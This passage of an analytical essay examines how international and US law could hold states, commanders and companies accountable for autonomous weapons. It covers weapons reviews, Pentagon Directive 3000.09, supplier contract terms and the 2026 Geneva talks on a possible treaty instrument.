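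In *War Torts*, Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, compares autonomous weapon systems with the machines of the Industrial Revolution, whose accidents led courts to develop modern tort law, the law of compensation for injuries. She proposes making states liable for serious violations of humanitarian law, whether or not anyone was morally to blame. Criminal law would still apply. Her proposal fits the problem well, because people injured by an unpredictable weapon need compensation more often than they need someone to blame. However, a claimant would still have to prove a serious violation, so she would get nothing if a careful and lawful strike killed her family. States would also have to agree to a tribunal, and those most likely to use these weapons would have the most reason to refuse.

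### Duties before use

Some of a state's duties apply before it uses a weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A state that skips the review breaches the Protocol even if the weapon never hurts anyone. Russia is a party, so the duty covered the experimental drone it used in Zaporizhzhia.

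The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but it reviewed weapons before the Protocol existed and still does. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, Army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough explain that American reviewers ask whether a weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate or belongs to a prohibited category. Reviewers can also recommend training or limits on use. These questions are easier to answer for a rifle or a shell, which stays much the same after approval, than for software whose reliability depends on where an army uses it.

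McKee and Colclough describe an exercise in which an enemy put tyres on its tanks and the opposing side's sensors stopped recognising them. The obvious response is to retrain the model, perhaps within hours. But under Army policy, a substantial change to a weapon's intended use or effects invalidates its legal approval, and a central office must review it again. McKee and Colclough think this office cannot keep up. They suggest letting lawyers in the field make the first review, or approving a base system once and leaving later changes to regional commands. They also want the Army to decide when a retrained model legally counts as a new weapon. The delay they describe is real, but a quick fix for tanks with tyres could make the system more likely to fire at lorries, and a lawyer in the field may have no test data to show this.

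McFarland values these reviews as a form of accountability in advance, but acknowledges that complex autonomous machines are technically difficult to review. A review that recorded a weakness could also help show, after a strike, what the state knew, although governments rarely publish their reviews.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, also requires autonomous weapon systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most such systems before development and again before fielding. The directive does not require a human to approve each attack, and what is "appropriate" varies with the weapon and the setting.

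That requirement may no longer apply. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that a January 2026 Defense Department memo on adopting AI faster "apparently removed" it. However, the article quotes no passage that repeals the requirement, and a strategy memo does not necessarily amend a standing directive. The directive is policy, so the department can change it without asking Congress. Removing the requirement would not change the country's international obligations, but it would take away a written standard that investigators could use to judge whether a commander or a designer had done enough.

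Human Rights Watch also reports that the government now requires AI suppliers to permit "any lawful use" of their products. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon rejected that limit in February 2026. Its competitor OpenAI accepted the new term. A supplier that accepts the term cannot set stricter limits than the law does, so more depends on how clear the law is.

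### The dispute over new rules

León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, argued in November 2026 that the proposals then before governments would leave an enforcement gap. His main example is a drone that flies on alone after the enemy has jammed its radio link. The latest report by the UN's group of governmental experts covers human control before and during deployment, but once the link is lost, only what people did before launch can count as control. Before launch, they have shown the software only a category of target, not the actual object it will hit. Castellanos-Jankiewicz accepts that such an attack could violate the duty to verify targets, but he expects that it will be hard to hold anyone accountable because nobody can check what the drone's sensors detected. He wants a binding treaty that places enforceable obligations on states that field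 unpredictable weapons and makes the companies that build them liable. The experts' report assigns no responsibility to these companies.

His argument is stronger for individuals and companies than for states. A state that launches a weapon it expects the enemy to jam has chosen to attack without being able to verify the target later, and a claimant can challenge that choice under the existing duty of precaution. Evidence can also survive, as it did when Ukrainian investigators read the code on the computer they recovered in Zaporizhzhia. A new obligation would help most if a body could hear claims under it, but Castellanos-Jankiewicz does not say how his obligations would be enforced.

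Governments met in Geneva a few days later under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons such as blinding lasers. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. But the conference decides by consensus, and Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" or a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. on 21 November, delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed the reference. The parties agreed to spend two years elaborating "an instrument" and left open whether it will be binding. Julien Thoni, the conference president, said in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) that the work should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids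 and which it allows states to regulate.

Campaigners called the result watered down, and it is a weak route to a ban, but it could still be of some use to claimants. Løvold reports that earlier drafts would mainly have had the instrument "clarify" or "codify" existing law, and Bo and colleagues identify unclear law as an obstacle to finding a breach. An agreed text on testing, or on verifying targets before a drone loses contact, would give a tribunal a standard to apply, even if the text were formally voluntary. But Russia and the United States can each veto any such text, and neither has much reason to spell out what would put it in breach.

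The United States maintains that existing rules are sufficient as long as states design and review autonomous weapons with humanitarian law in mind. Several writers agree that existing law at least applies to them. Valentin Jeutner, whose chapter abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Jeutner on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons* (2026), argues that comprehensive law already covers them, as it came to cover submarines and aircraft. According to Alternatives Humanitaires (2026), the experts' talks have reaffirmed that a state remains responsible for the AI it deploys in armed conflict. Filler attributes any accountability gap to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions. He fears that layers of computation will work as a "moral car wash", letting leaders regard violence as technically authorised and not as their own decision.

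Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the US Air Force, argues in *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons* (2026) that governments should punish people who release indiscriminate weapons on civilians, whatever tools they use, rather than ban the technology. He admits that states may not enforce the law of armed conflict consistently, and that lawyers would have to work out who in the chain of control is responsible. State responsibility largely avoids the problem of identifying that person, because the claimant can proceed against the state without choosing between the programmer and the commander. It does much less to solve the problem of inconsistent enforcement, since a government that ignores the law can usually also refuse to appear before a court.
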